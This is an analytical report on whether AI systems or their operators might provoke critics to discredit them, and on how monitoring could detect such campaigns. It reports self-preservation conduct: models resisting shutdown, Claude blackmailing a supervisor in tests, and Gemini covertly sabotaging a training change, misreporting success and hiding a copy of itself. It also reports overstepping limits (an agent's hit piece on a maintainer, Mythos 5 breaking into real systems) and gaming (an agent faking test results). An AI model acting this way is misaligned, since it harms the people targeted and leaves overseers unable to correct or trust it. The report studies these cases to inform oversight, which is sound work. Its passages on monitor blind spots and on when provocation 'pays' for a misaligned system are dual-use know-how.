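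AI can already do much of the work of choosing critics and writing the story about them. It is uncertain how well AI can enrage a particular critic, because hardly anyone has measured this. On present evidence, the main constraint is the fourth step, getting the operator's framing to people who will pay attention to it. Now that text is easier to produce, this step has, if anything, become harder, because people have more text to choose from.

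The last step, collecting the benefit, usually depends on the same people. A model can draft a letter that asks the county to ban gatherings, but officials have to decide that they want a ban. Hui Bo's case suggests a way around this. If the user's account is right, the operators didn't need the public to notice his angry replies, because they aimed their complaints at X's automated enforcement. A provoker whose audience is a moderation system doesn't have to compete for attention. (The user also quoted a Chinese official on an attempt to get a platform to remove content with forged documents from an American county court. The operators didn't finish it, but the official thought it showed potential.)

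An operator that already has an audience is in a much better position too. Such operators include state broadcasters, firms that can pay popular influencers, and the companies that make chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some of them have the kind of long political conversation that the experiments had to pay people to have. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt contests of persuasion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These studies contain no evidence that a company has used its chatbot to turn people against its critics.

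## Would an AI system provoke its critics for its own ends?

In the real campaigns described so far, people wanted the critics weakened, and AI systems at most helped them. A misaligned AI would need its own reason to weaken its critics. The reason usually given is self-preservation, because a system that has been switched off can do little to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

### The argument from self-preservation

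The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any efficient goal-directed system would develop sub-goals such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, whatever its main goal was and even if nobody had programmed it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the idea as "instrumental convergence", according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026).

Applied to critics, the argument goes like this:

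1. Many goals are easier to reach if nobody corrects the system or shuts it down.
2. A capable system with such a goal will therefore try to avoid correction and shutdown.
3. Critics make correction and shutdown more likely.
4. Discredited critics are less of an obstacle.
5. Provoking critics is sometimes the best available way to discredit them.

Omohundro and Bostrom defend the claim that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also defends it, treating a human's power to override a system as an obstacle to almost any goal the system might have. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has criticised arguments of this kind, but even he finds some bias towards keeping one's existing desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. *The Veto Variable* concedes that the argument shows a system would have an incentive but doesn't predict what the system will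 do.

Most of the doubt is about whether an AI system would be likely to provoke its critics just because doing so would be useful. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise have several goals, some of which might rule out attacking its critics.

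Thorstad mainly argues against a much larger claim, that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want. Provoking a few critics takes far less ruthlessness. Thorstad says he might bend his scruples from time to time, and a system that would never harm millions of people might still bend its own enough to bait a critic. His objection is therefore weaker here than it is against the larger claim.

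In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but concludes that the idea may not help much in predicting behaviour. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. But such an agent would have little reason to worry about small opponents such as a residents' association.

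The claims about critics depend on who the critics are. A regulator or a company's own safety staff might get a system shut down, while a petition about an aquifer probably wouldn't. Even a system determined to avoid shutdown would have many other options, such as hiding its faults, copying itself elsewhere or becoming too useful to lose, so the general argument gives no reason to expect provocation in particular.

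### Resisting shutdown and blackmailing supervisors

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, though not always for the reason the argument suggests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) still answered later problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

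Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut their rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. It also disappeared when they told the models the reason for the shutdown, that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. A system that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing that, so it looks more as if the models had been trying to finish the maths.

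The blackmail experiments are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested models from many developers in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, Claude could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

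The set-up was very artificial, since the researchers had put the threat, the deadline and the compromising secret in the same inbox. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training text. The later safety training used mostly ordinary chats and did too little to discourage blackmail by a model with access to tools. This explanation fits a model continuing a familiar kind of story at least as well as it fits one working out how to survive.

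Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail in every run of this test, but that is partly because the models recognise the test. The Haiku 4.5 system card, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says that the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the result to show how it would behave in a real emergency. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

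Blackmail shows that a model will sometimes attack the person about to shut it down, but provocation works in almost the opposite way because it needs the victim to make a scene in public rather than keep quiet. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that researchers have rarely tested whether AI systems will coerce anyone. Provocation seems to have received even less attention.

### A confession meant to start an investigation

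In these experiments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to provocation. Lynch and colleagues placed it in a simulated AI research team that was about to change another model's training. Gemini had objected that the change would prevent that model from withdrawing its consent. The project lead overruled it and restricted what it could post.

Gemini wrote in its reasoning that if it openly cancelled the job, the team would probably restart it, so it had to "intervene subtly". It secretly made the change ineffective and reported that everything had gone well. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19.

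In one variant of the scenario, the project lead caught Gemini. Gemini then intended to use its opponents' alarm against their own plans by confessing that it was a misaligned agent. It expected the news to set off a massive investigation that would stop the team from going ahead.

This still differs from the strategy, because Gemini didn't expect anyone to think worse of the research team. People would have blamed Gemini, and it was protecting another model rather than itself. The researchers were also searching for failures, and in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini remarked that the situation might be a test. Only one of the eleven other models they tried interfered covertly, in one of 20 runs.

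### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on its own with very broad permissions. It had submitted a small change to speed up code in matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, turned the change down because the maintainers had set that task aside for human newcomers. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice.

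Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post, about 1,100 words long, was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Six days later the agent's owner came forward anonymously and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it went up. The owner had mostly left the agent alone, answering its questions about other people's comments with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". After people complained about the post, the owner told the agent to "act more professional" but kept it running.

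The owner also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." The agent could edit this file, and the owner didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

Nobody can check most of the owner's account. Shambaugh found from public records that the agent had published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that it was working by itself. But the owner could have sent it a message at any point during that time. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the owner directed or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%.

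Even if the agent did act alone, this was probably not provocation. The post was meant to make Shambaugh give in, and it could have done that whether or not he lost his temper. He kept his temper and spent hours that day writing a careful reply. There is no sign that the agent hoped for an outburst or planned to use one. It later posted an apology and, as far as Shambaugh could tell, didn't attack anyone else.

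The attack won over some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his account of events or the full discussion. But the attack didn't achieve the agent's goal. The maintainers decided the improvement wasn't worth having anyway. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive.

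### Recklessness without concealment

Far more serious harm has come from models that were trying to finish an assigned task. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that the exercise had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

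Anthropic found that the models were reckless in pursuing the task and tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. The finding about concealment is complicated by Mythos 5's answers when researchers questioned it afterwards: it was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic's assessment doesn't cover a separate incident reported by UK government testers.

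All of this looks more like the way the data centre company's system drifted into teasing a resident than like self-preservation. A model that explains away signs that its target is real might also explain away signs that its replies are hurting people. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

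Newer models do better but still behave this way at times. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. These tests don't cover an instruction to win a public argument, which falls somewhere between ordinary use and an attack.

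### The users who fought for GPT-4o

A model can also benefit from a backlash it did not plan. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o."

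Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag, from 381 accounts. In about 27% of the posts, the writers expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and in about 13% they said they depended on it for work or other practical purposes. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. These are ordinary reasons to protest, and they explain the campaign without any plan by GPT-4o.

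In role-play tests by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, GPT-4o played safety-critical software and avoided handing over to a safer replacement in up to 72% of scenarios, according to iAfrica. Someone could cite this as evidence that an AI system would plan to provoke its critics, but the result depended heavily on how Adler framed the situation, and keeping control in a role play is very different from organising thousands of protesters.

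A model's popularity could protect it without the model intending anything. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbot personas, many running on GPT-4o, that led their users to promote the personas' interests online. *Persona Parasitology* argues that a persona's intentions are separate from whatever makes it spread, so even one that sincerely wants to live peacefully with people can be part of a pattern that spreads at their expense. If companies hesitate to retire models that people love, those models will last longer than others, whether or not they tried to be lovable for that reason.

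The protection lasted about six months. OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Gizmochina (2026) reported that a petition with more than 22,000 signatures didn't change the company's decision. Still, being liked delayed GPT-4o's retirement, while MJ Rathbun seems to have been switched off because of its attack.

### Provoking critics or staying quiet

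None of these cases shows an AI system deliberately provoking its opponents to exploit their reaction, and there doesn't seem to be a well-documented case elsewhere. When real agents misbehave, they more often try to keep people calm. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of reported incidents, includes a coding agent that kept saying it had fixed a fault when it hadn't, then faked results to make the repair look successful. It told the user it had done this "so you'd stop being angry".

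That agent's instinct would probably serve a misaligned AI well, though its honesty might not. People rarely investigate a system that is quiet and useful, and they tend to give it more access over time. A provocation makes them look more closely. After the attack on Shambaugh, strangers helped him reconstruct the agent's activity hour by hour, and the story reached the international press. Gemini seems to have recognised this problem in the simulated research team, where it first chose to work unnoticed and turned to causing alarm only after it was caught.

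Public anger could also lead to regulation. Shambaugh responded to the attack by calling for rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and make the owners liable for what they do. One victim's proposal is weak evidence of a general tendency, but Alex Bores also gained support after an AI industry group attacked him. A system that attacks people who want AI regulated therefore can't count on weakening them.

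Exposure is also worse for a misaligned AI than for a company, because it could lead to the shutdown the AI was trying to avoid.

This makes the choice depend mostly on how likely shutdown already is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provocation has a 20% chance of being traced, which would make shutdown certain, and that an untraced one cuts the chance of shutdown by a quarter. If the chance of shutdown is 10%, the system has a 90% chance of surviving if it stays quiet and a 74% chance if it provokes its critics. If the chance of shutdown is 90%, those figures are 10% and 26%. The two options are equal when the chance of shutdown is 50%.

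Provocation would be more attractive if the critics were already divided, because one ugly incident might be enough to break up their alliance. If the provocation halved the chance of shutdown instead of cutting it by a quarter, the break-even point would fall from 50% to about 33%.

A commercial AI model also has less to gain from patience than it first appears, because companies replace their models often, including well-behaved ones. GPT-4o was extremely popular with some users, but it was still gone from ChatGPT within a year of its first removal. A model that cared about its own survival, and not just about whether later models would share its goals, might conclude that it had little to lose.

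But an imminent shutdown often leaves no time for provocation. In the blackmail scenario, the model had until five o'clock, which was too soon for a public quarrel to save it. One supervisor could also make the decision alone, so it didn't depend on public opinion. A system in that position would do better to hide a copy of itself. Gemini did roughly this when Lynch and colleagues simulated a case like Shambaugh's and told it to shut down gracefully. It put its memory files on a public website and asked readers to copy them. When its owner objected, it took down the public request but kept a secret copy.

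Provocation makes most sense for a system whose future depends on a vote or a regulator's decision a few weeks away and whose critics already distrust each other, especially if the operator also wants those critics weakened.

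## What would monitoring look for, and could it find it?

The wording of an insult rarely shows whether anybody planned it, so monitors have to look for other evidence. That evidence could be in the AI developer's records, on the platforms where the posts appear, or in the dates of votes that a provocation might influence. In all three places, existing methods are better at finding organised activity than provocation.

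### Testing models before release

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a category that comes close, "harmful manipulation", to its safety framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

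Google DeepMind (2026) describes its tests on human volunteers. Researchers measure volunteers' attitudes, randomly assign the volunteers to a model with explicit steering, a model without it, or no AI, then measure their attitudes again and see what they do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) presents such experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. They measure efficacy (whether the model changed what people believed or did) and propensity (how often it used manipulative techniques).

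These tests track the person who talks to the model, but a provocation is sent to one person to influence others. A test for provocation would need one group of volunteers to receive teasing replies and a second group to watch and say who had behaved badly. It would also need a polite model for comparison, since some people would lose their tempers anyway. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

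Propensity scores could still help identify models that need a closer look. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer conversations, compared 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30, significantly different from the other nine. Twelve of the models also had general ability scores, and these four were among the top five. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, ranked second in ability but didn't score above 30 for manipulation. So a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative, though one exception is thin evidence about what makes the difference.

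Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places harmful manipulation under misuse, while its part on misalignment covers stealth and AI research. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, the framework still treats manipulation, like chemical weapons and cyberattacks, as something people might use a model for. That classification fits a company that orders a provocation, but it poorly fits the data centre company's system, which began teasing because it seemed to work.

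Pre-release tests also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a long time. When staff began using it on a limited basis, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. A six-week provocation campaign would also be a long task, so a problem might appear only late in it.

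### Reading a model's reasoning and actions

A developer can monitor a model once it is in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic, meant to catch misaligned or unauthorised behaviour before an incident gets worse. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, simple detectors that read the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Above them are a second AI model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people who respond.

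A reviewer would have a good chance of catching a system that wrote its plan down. If the data centre company's system noted, before answering a resident, that he usually snaps after the second joke, the note would reveal the plan. But a system that has learned from survey results which replies work may never write such a note. In its reasoning, it might write only that a light tone suits the thread.

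The pattern of its actions would then be better evidence. Suppose the system sends 5% of its replies to that resident in the first week and 40% in the fourth. Each reply will look like a mild joke to a reviewer that reads them one at a time, but a reviewer that counts replies per person will notice the increase.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that people don't yet understand their limits well.

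Users' reactions are another source of warnings. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can study users' responses to find misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. In a provocation, though, the user is the company's press office, which is pleased with its survey results, while the angry people are those who read the system's posts. A monitor would have to treat their anger as a warning too, but many people are angry with data centre companies for other reasons.

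OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of real internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Tests on known incidents can show what share of problems the monitors catch, and audits can help estimate what they miss or flag wrongly. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else seems to have published such figures for provocation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also raises the question of whether test results carry over to real use, since a model may recognise that it is being tested.

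### Who asked for what

If a person ordered the provocation, the request may be the best evidence. OpenAI learned of the operation against the dissident Hui Bo because a user asked ChatGPT to edit a report on it. The date of a request can also be evidence. If the data centre company asked on Thursday for a statement about extremists cutting its fence, and residents cut the fence on Saturday, the timing would suggest that the company knew about it in advance.

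However, many requests would look harmless on their own. It is normal to ask a writing tool for a friendly, slightly teasing reply to a neighbour. The developer also has no record of what people do with a model that runs on their own computers.

The hardest case is an AI company that provokes its own critics, because the company holds the logs. Outsiders would need a court order, a regulator's powers or a whistle-blower to see them, much as it took a burglary and then a Senate committee to expose the FBI's files. The company's monitoring team might notice the campaign first, but its members would have to report their own employer.

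### Shared wording, shared targets

People outside the company can at least compare public posts. In early November 2026, after a damaging newspaper story about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dozens of accounts on X defended him. Six made the same point, in nearly the same words, about which chips Nvidia was keeping out of China. Model Republic identified the accounts as part of a network of more than 400 apparent fakes, which had been posting about Nvidia and chip exports on X, Bluesky and Reddit for a year.

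Similar wording is weak evidence by itself. Real supporters copy each other, and campaign groups hand out text for members to paste. The case for a network rests on several signs that point the same way:

- One account sent the same reply to a member of Congress three times in eight minutes.
- Dozens of the accounts had replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter limits on chip sales.
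- X listed about 80% of the accounts as American, but for nearly all of those it warned that the location might be wrong.
- The same network supported the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war.

The last of these is probably the hardest to explain innocently. An American nurse's aide might well have views on chip exports or on Sudan, but it would be strange for a large group of supposedly unconnected Americans to care about and agree on both.

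Some of the posts could serve as provocations. One account told McGuire, "You're incredibly loud but no substance!", and another replied "Peabrains" to a House committee. But a contractor may insult a client's opponents only to have activity to list in its monthly report, and we can't tell from the insults alone whether anyone wanted an angry reply.

Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business, but the client is still unidentified. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to identify their source. Anyone else who wanted more chip sales to China could also have had a reason to pay for the accounts.

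An AI system's posts sometimes reveal that an AI wrote them. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes 686 accounts on X that posed as American conservatives and posted more than 130,000 replies before the 2024 election. In May that year, one of the accounts told a senator that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI and offered to help with any questions. The operator later switched to a model with fewer restrictions, but that model kept adding notes to its posts about the instructions it had followed, including one that the post didn't mention Israel, as specified.

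A slip like that is nearly conclusive evidence that AI wrote the post. But such slips depend on a careless operator, and newer models probably make fewer of them. Much of what the network posted was about baseball, hockey and other sports, which Linvill and Warren think was camouflage. Its accounts never answered anyone who replied to them, so the network apparently wasn't meant to start quarrels.

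### Following the links

The investigation of the marketing firm Urban Legend relied on links. The firm pays influencers by results, so it has to know whose post brought in each reader. Philip Dowdell of Model Republic worked backwards from the tracking:

1. A reader clicks a shortened link in an influencer's post.
2. The link goes first to an address at mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the influencer and the campaign.
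3. Almost instantly, the reader arrives at the article, often with the words "urban_legend" in the page's address as the source of the visit.

Tracking clicks is routine online, but this case stood out because a middleman did it rather than the destination website. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts, most of them on subjects other than AI, whose links went through mycreator.studio.

He then had to show that mycreator.studio belonged to Urban Legend. In 2022 WIRED had identified another web address that the firm used, and links to that address were passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. An influencer who told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend had used such links. Every page that listed a source for the visit listed Urban Legend. An archived copy of the firm's software from 2023 also contained the terms on which it paid influencers.

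This is stronger evidence than similar wording, because two strangers can easily write the same sentence about chips but are very unlikely to send readers through the same private tracking address by coincidence. The method can miss campaigns that pay a flat fee, though, since they don't need to count clicks.

Some of the articles also seem to have been paid for. The website Trending Politics published five of them and filed four as sponsored. Another site, Upward News, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication. The short gap suggests an arrangement, though the firm may just have been quick to spot a useful article.

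As with the Nvidia accounts, the evidence mostly leads no further than a contractor with many possible clients. Most of the posts were also ordinary promotion, and the tracking counted clicks, sign-ups and donations, not angry critics.

### What an account's location reveals

In November 2025, X began to show where accounts are based. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers* that MAGA NATION, an account with more than 400,000 followers, was based in Eastern Europe, at least according to X. An Ivanka Trump fan account with over a million followers was apparently based in Nigeria.

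X also placed the American video-maker Hank Green in Japan. People who opened an account while travelling, or who use a VPN, can show up in the wrong country. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on the first day that the data were "not 100%" and the next day promised an upgrade with accuracy of "nearly 99.99%", but neither remark is a measured error rate.

Even a perfectly accurate location would prove little. Plenty of people abroad have sincere opinions about American politics, and there was no evidence that the newly revealed accounts had links to foreign governments. An accurate location also wouldn't expose an operator who lives in the country they are trying to influence, as would be likely with an account like John Doomer. The feature is most useful for catching users who lie about where they are. For example, an account that claims to belong to a member of the residents' association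 and complains about the taste of the town's water, but posts from another continent, would warrant investigation.

### Most flagged posts will be genuine

Even a good test for planted posts will mostly flag genuine ones if planted posts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that critics of AI appear to have written 1,000 inflammatory posts and that a provoker planted 20 of them. A test that catches 80% of the planted posts and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones will flag 16 planted posts and 98 genuine ones. Only about 14% of the 114 flagged posts are planted.

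A second test of the same quality, applied to the 114, helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

| Tests a post has to fail | Planted posts flagged, out of 20 | Genuine posts flagged, out of 980 | Planted share of flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Two | about 13 | about 10 | 57% |
| Three | about 10 | about 1 | 91% |

Using three tests together brings this improvement but misses about half of the planted posts. Someone who wants to accuse a named person should accept those misses, but someone who only wants to know whether a campaign exists may prefer to use one test and check the results by hand.

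It is also hard to find tests that make independent mistakes. If the first test looks for repeated phrases and the second looks for posts that appear close together, both will flag a real association that emails its members a sample message. If the second test wrongly flags half of the 98 genuine posts instead of a tenth, the planted share rises only from 14% to about 21%. A test of wording and a test of links are more likely to make different mistakes, which is one reason the Urban Legend investigation is persuasive.

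Starting with a smaller pool also helps. If investigators have found one fake account and examine only the accounts that share its tracking links or its odd mix of causes, perhaps half of those accounts' posts are planted. The same single test would then be right about 89% of the time when it flagged a post.

Developers have the opposite problem, because they have to search an enormous pool of requests to a model. Suppose 10 out of a million requests belong to a provocation campaign. A monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one ordinary request in a thousand would produce 8 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. This is a good reason to monitor in layers, with quick checks that filter out most of the traffic before a slower investigation of the rest.

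Nobody can do these calculations with real numbers yet. To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need a set of posts whose true origin they know. They can get one from networks that platforms or developers have already exposed, but those were the easiest to catch. A test that does well on them may do much worse on networks that haven't been exposed.

### Do provocations cluster before votes?

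Suppose a data centre company makes 12 inflammatory statements about its critics over two years, in several towns. The weeks just before permit votes make up 20% of that time, so about two of the statements should fall in those weeks by chance, but seven do. If the dates were random, the chance of seven or more would be about 0.4%.

To judge whether that pattern is suspicious, the inflammatory statements should be compared with the company's other statements, rather than with the share of the calendar those weeks take up. Companies talk more before a vote because reporters call them and residents challenge them. If 55% of all the company's public statements fall in those weeks, then six or seven of the 12 inflammatory ones should fall there too, and they are no more concentrated before votes than the rest.

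Searching many companies raises the risk of a false positive. An investigator who checks 200 innocent companies has a better than even chance of finding at least one that passes the 0.4% threshold by luck. The investigator should therefore choose the suspect and the test before looking at the dates, or confirm the pattern on new votes.

Real campaigns follow the political calendar. The accounts that Linvill and Warren studied posted fairly little until just before the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in late June 2024, then had several days with over 1,000 replies. They also posted more than 2,800 times about one Republican primary in Arizona. But genuine voters also talk more about politics around debates and primaries, and leaked instructions, rather than the timing of its posts, revealed this network.

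A better timing test would compare votes where a provocation could help the company with votes where it couldn't. If the company insults its critics before close votes but stays polite before votes it is certain to win, ordinary pre-vote chatter becomes a less convincing explanation for the insults. Djourelova and Durante's study of executive orders used a similar comparison. In the company's case, this pattern wouldn't prove that the insults were strategic, because people are more tense before a close vote and may be ruder for that reason.

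With one town and one vote, there is no pattern to test. The first time a company does this, the calendar is almost useless.

### Was the framing ready before the reaction?

If a press office prepares to blame critics for something they haven't done yet, that is evidence that it planned to provoke them. Investigators could look for preparations made before a protest, such as a dated draft statement, a website registration, advertising booked for the day after, or instructions to a photographer.

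Early preparation is often innocent. A company that expects sixty angry people at its gate is sensible to have a statement ready, probably with a line about safety. The amount of detail matters more than the date. A draft that leaves the number of arrests blank suggests ordinary caution, but one written on Thursday that describes how three people cut the fence on Saturday suggests that the company knew beforehand.

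Even that draft wouldn't prove provocation, because it would also fit what Marx called nonenforcement. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know how the company found out, and in particular whether one of its own people suggested cutting the fence.

Speed used to be evidence of planning as well. A detailed, well-illustrated attack on the critics that appeared within an hour of a protest would once have required preparation. AI systems can now produce one in minutes, so a fast response is much weaker evidence than it was.

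### Intent, and what a clean result is worth

Similar wording can connect accounts to each other, tracking links can connect them to a contractor, and payment records can connect the contractor to a client, but none of this evidence shows what the client wanted. The same rude posts from a hundred paid accounts could come from a company that hopes critics will lose control, one that wants to scare them off, or one whose managers heard from a consultant that hiring such accounts is standard practice.

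Written plans and witness testimony can show intent. San Diego's FBI agents left many written plans because they had to ask headquarters for permission. A small press office that makes its decisions in conversation leaves far fewer. Investigators can use monitoring to decide whose plans and messages to demand, but it can't substitute for that evidence.

Finding nothing is also weak evidence that no campaign exists. If there is a 10% chance that a company is running a provocation campaign, and monitoring would uncover such a campaign 30% of the time, a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 7%. A clean result would be more reassuring if monitoring found most campaigns, but nobody knows what share it finds.

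Investigators can rerun the same situation with an AI system, which they can't do with a press officer. They could give copies of the data centre company's system the same residents and threads but withhold the survey results. If the copies stop teasing the short-tempered resident, and start again when the results are restored, the results were driving the behaviour. To find out whether the company knew, investigators would also have to establish who read the system's reports and what they did next.

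## How can people guard against provocation without suspecting every critic?

Outsiders can rarely prove what a provoker intended, so people rely on suspicion, which is easy to misuse. Members of a protest group who have read about COINTELPRO may decide that every hothead among them is an agent, and falsely label a loyal member as an informer even if the FBI has played no part. A company can encourage similar suspicion in the public by suggesting that someone else controls the people who object to its plans. In 2026, supporters of the AI industry often said this about Americans who opposed data centres, usually naming China as the one in control.

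### Blaming China for the data centre revolt

The accusation had some basis. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that were probably run from China. The people using the first group posed as Americans and asked for comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. They probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The second group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

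Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement, and it found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread beyond the operation's own activity. This finding is more believable because OpenAI needs data centres and would have gained more from reporting that the campaign had worked. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, "The debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

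In July, Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats, published *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026). It counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media over six months, or about four a day. It also found people in Bangladesh running Facebook groups with names like "Life in Oklahoma" and filling them with AI-generated pictures. But the fabricated stories it attributes to a Russian operation called Storm-1516 were about a data centre in Armenia. Alethea says that American opposition to data centres is real and that foreign governments did not create it.

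X announced in August that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, complains that politicians were already talking as if all 200,000 had been posting attacks on data centres. She also reports that Darren Linvill, whose work on fake conservative accounts is discussed above, reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

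In a letter published in July, before X's announcement, six members of the House of Representatives asked the Justice Department to investigate whether any advocacy groups with foreign links had broken disclosure laws (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). These laws include the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register with the government. The members relied partly on work by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that had traced money from Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, to American left-wing groups.

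The Washington Examiner op-ed *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement*, which sets out the institute's case, also cites more than $2 billion that foundations linked to a Swiss and a British billionaire gave to American nonprofits. Much of that money supported climate activism, and the total doesn't show how much, if any, paid for opposition to data centres.

The accusers' best example is probably a small coalition of residents in Georgia that blocked a $1.6 billion data centre near Atlanta. Catenacci (2026), in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, reports that they were helped by a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a Marxist-Leninist group with links to China. Even Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that such groups have blocked data centres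 in one or two places. But residents can have good reasons to object to noise and higher bills even if communists help them organise.

In Utah the accusation looks much weaker. Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television programme *Shark Tank*, said that several local groups had Chinese backing. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* quotes baffled staff at two of them. A woman from one said, "We are certainly not a Chinese cell," and O'Leary had named people who no longer worked at the other.

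### What the polls can settle

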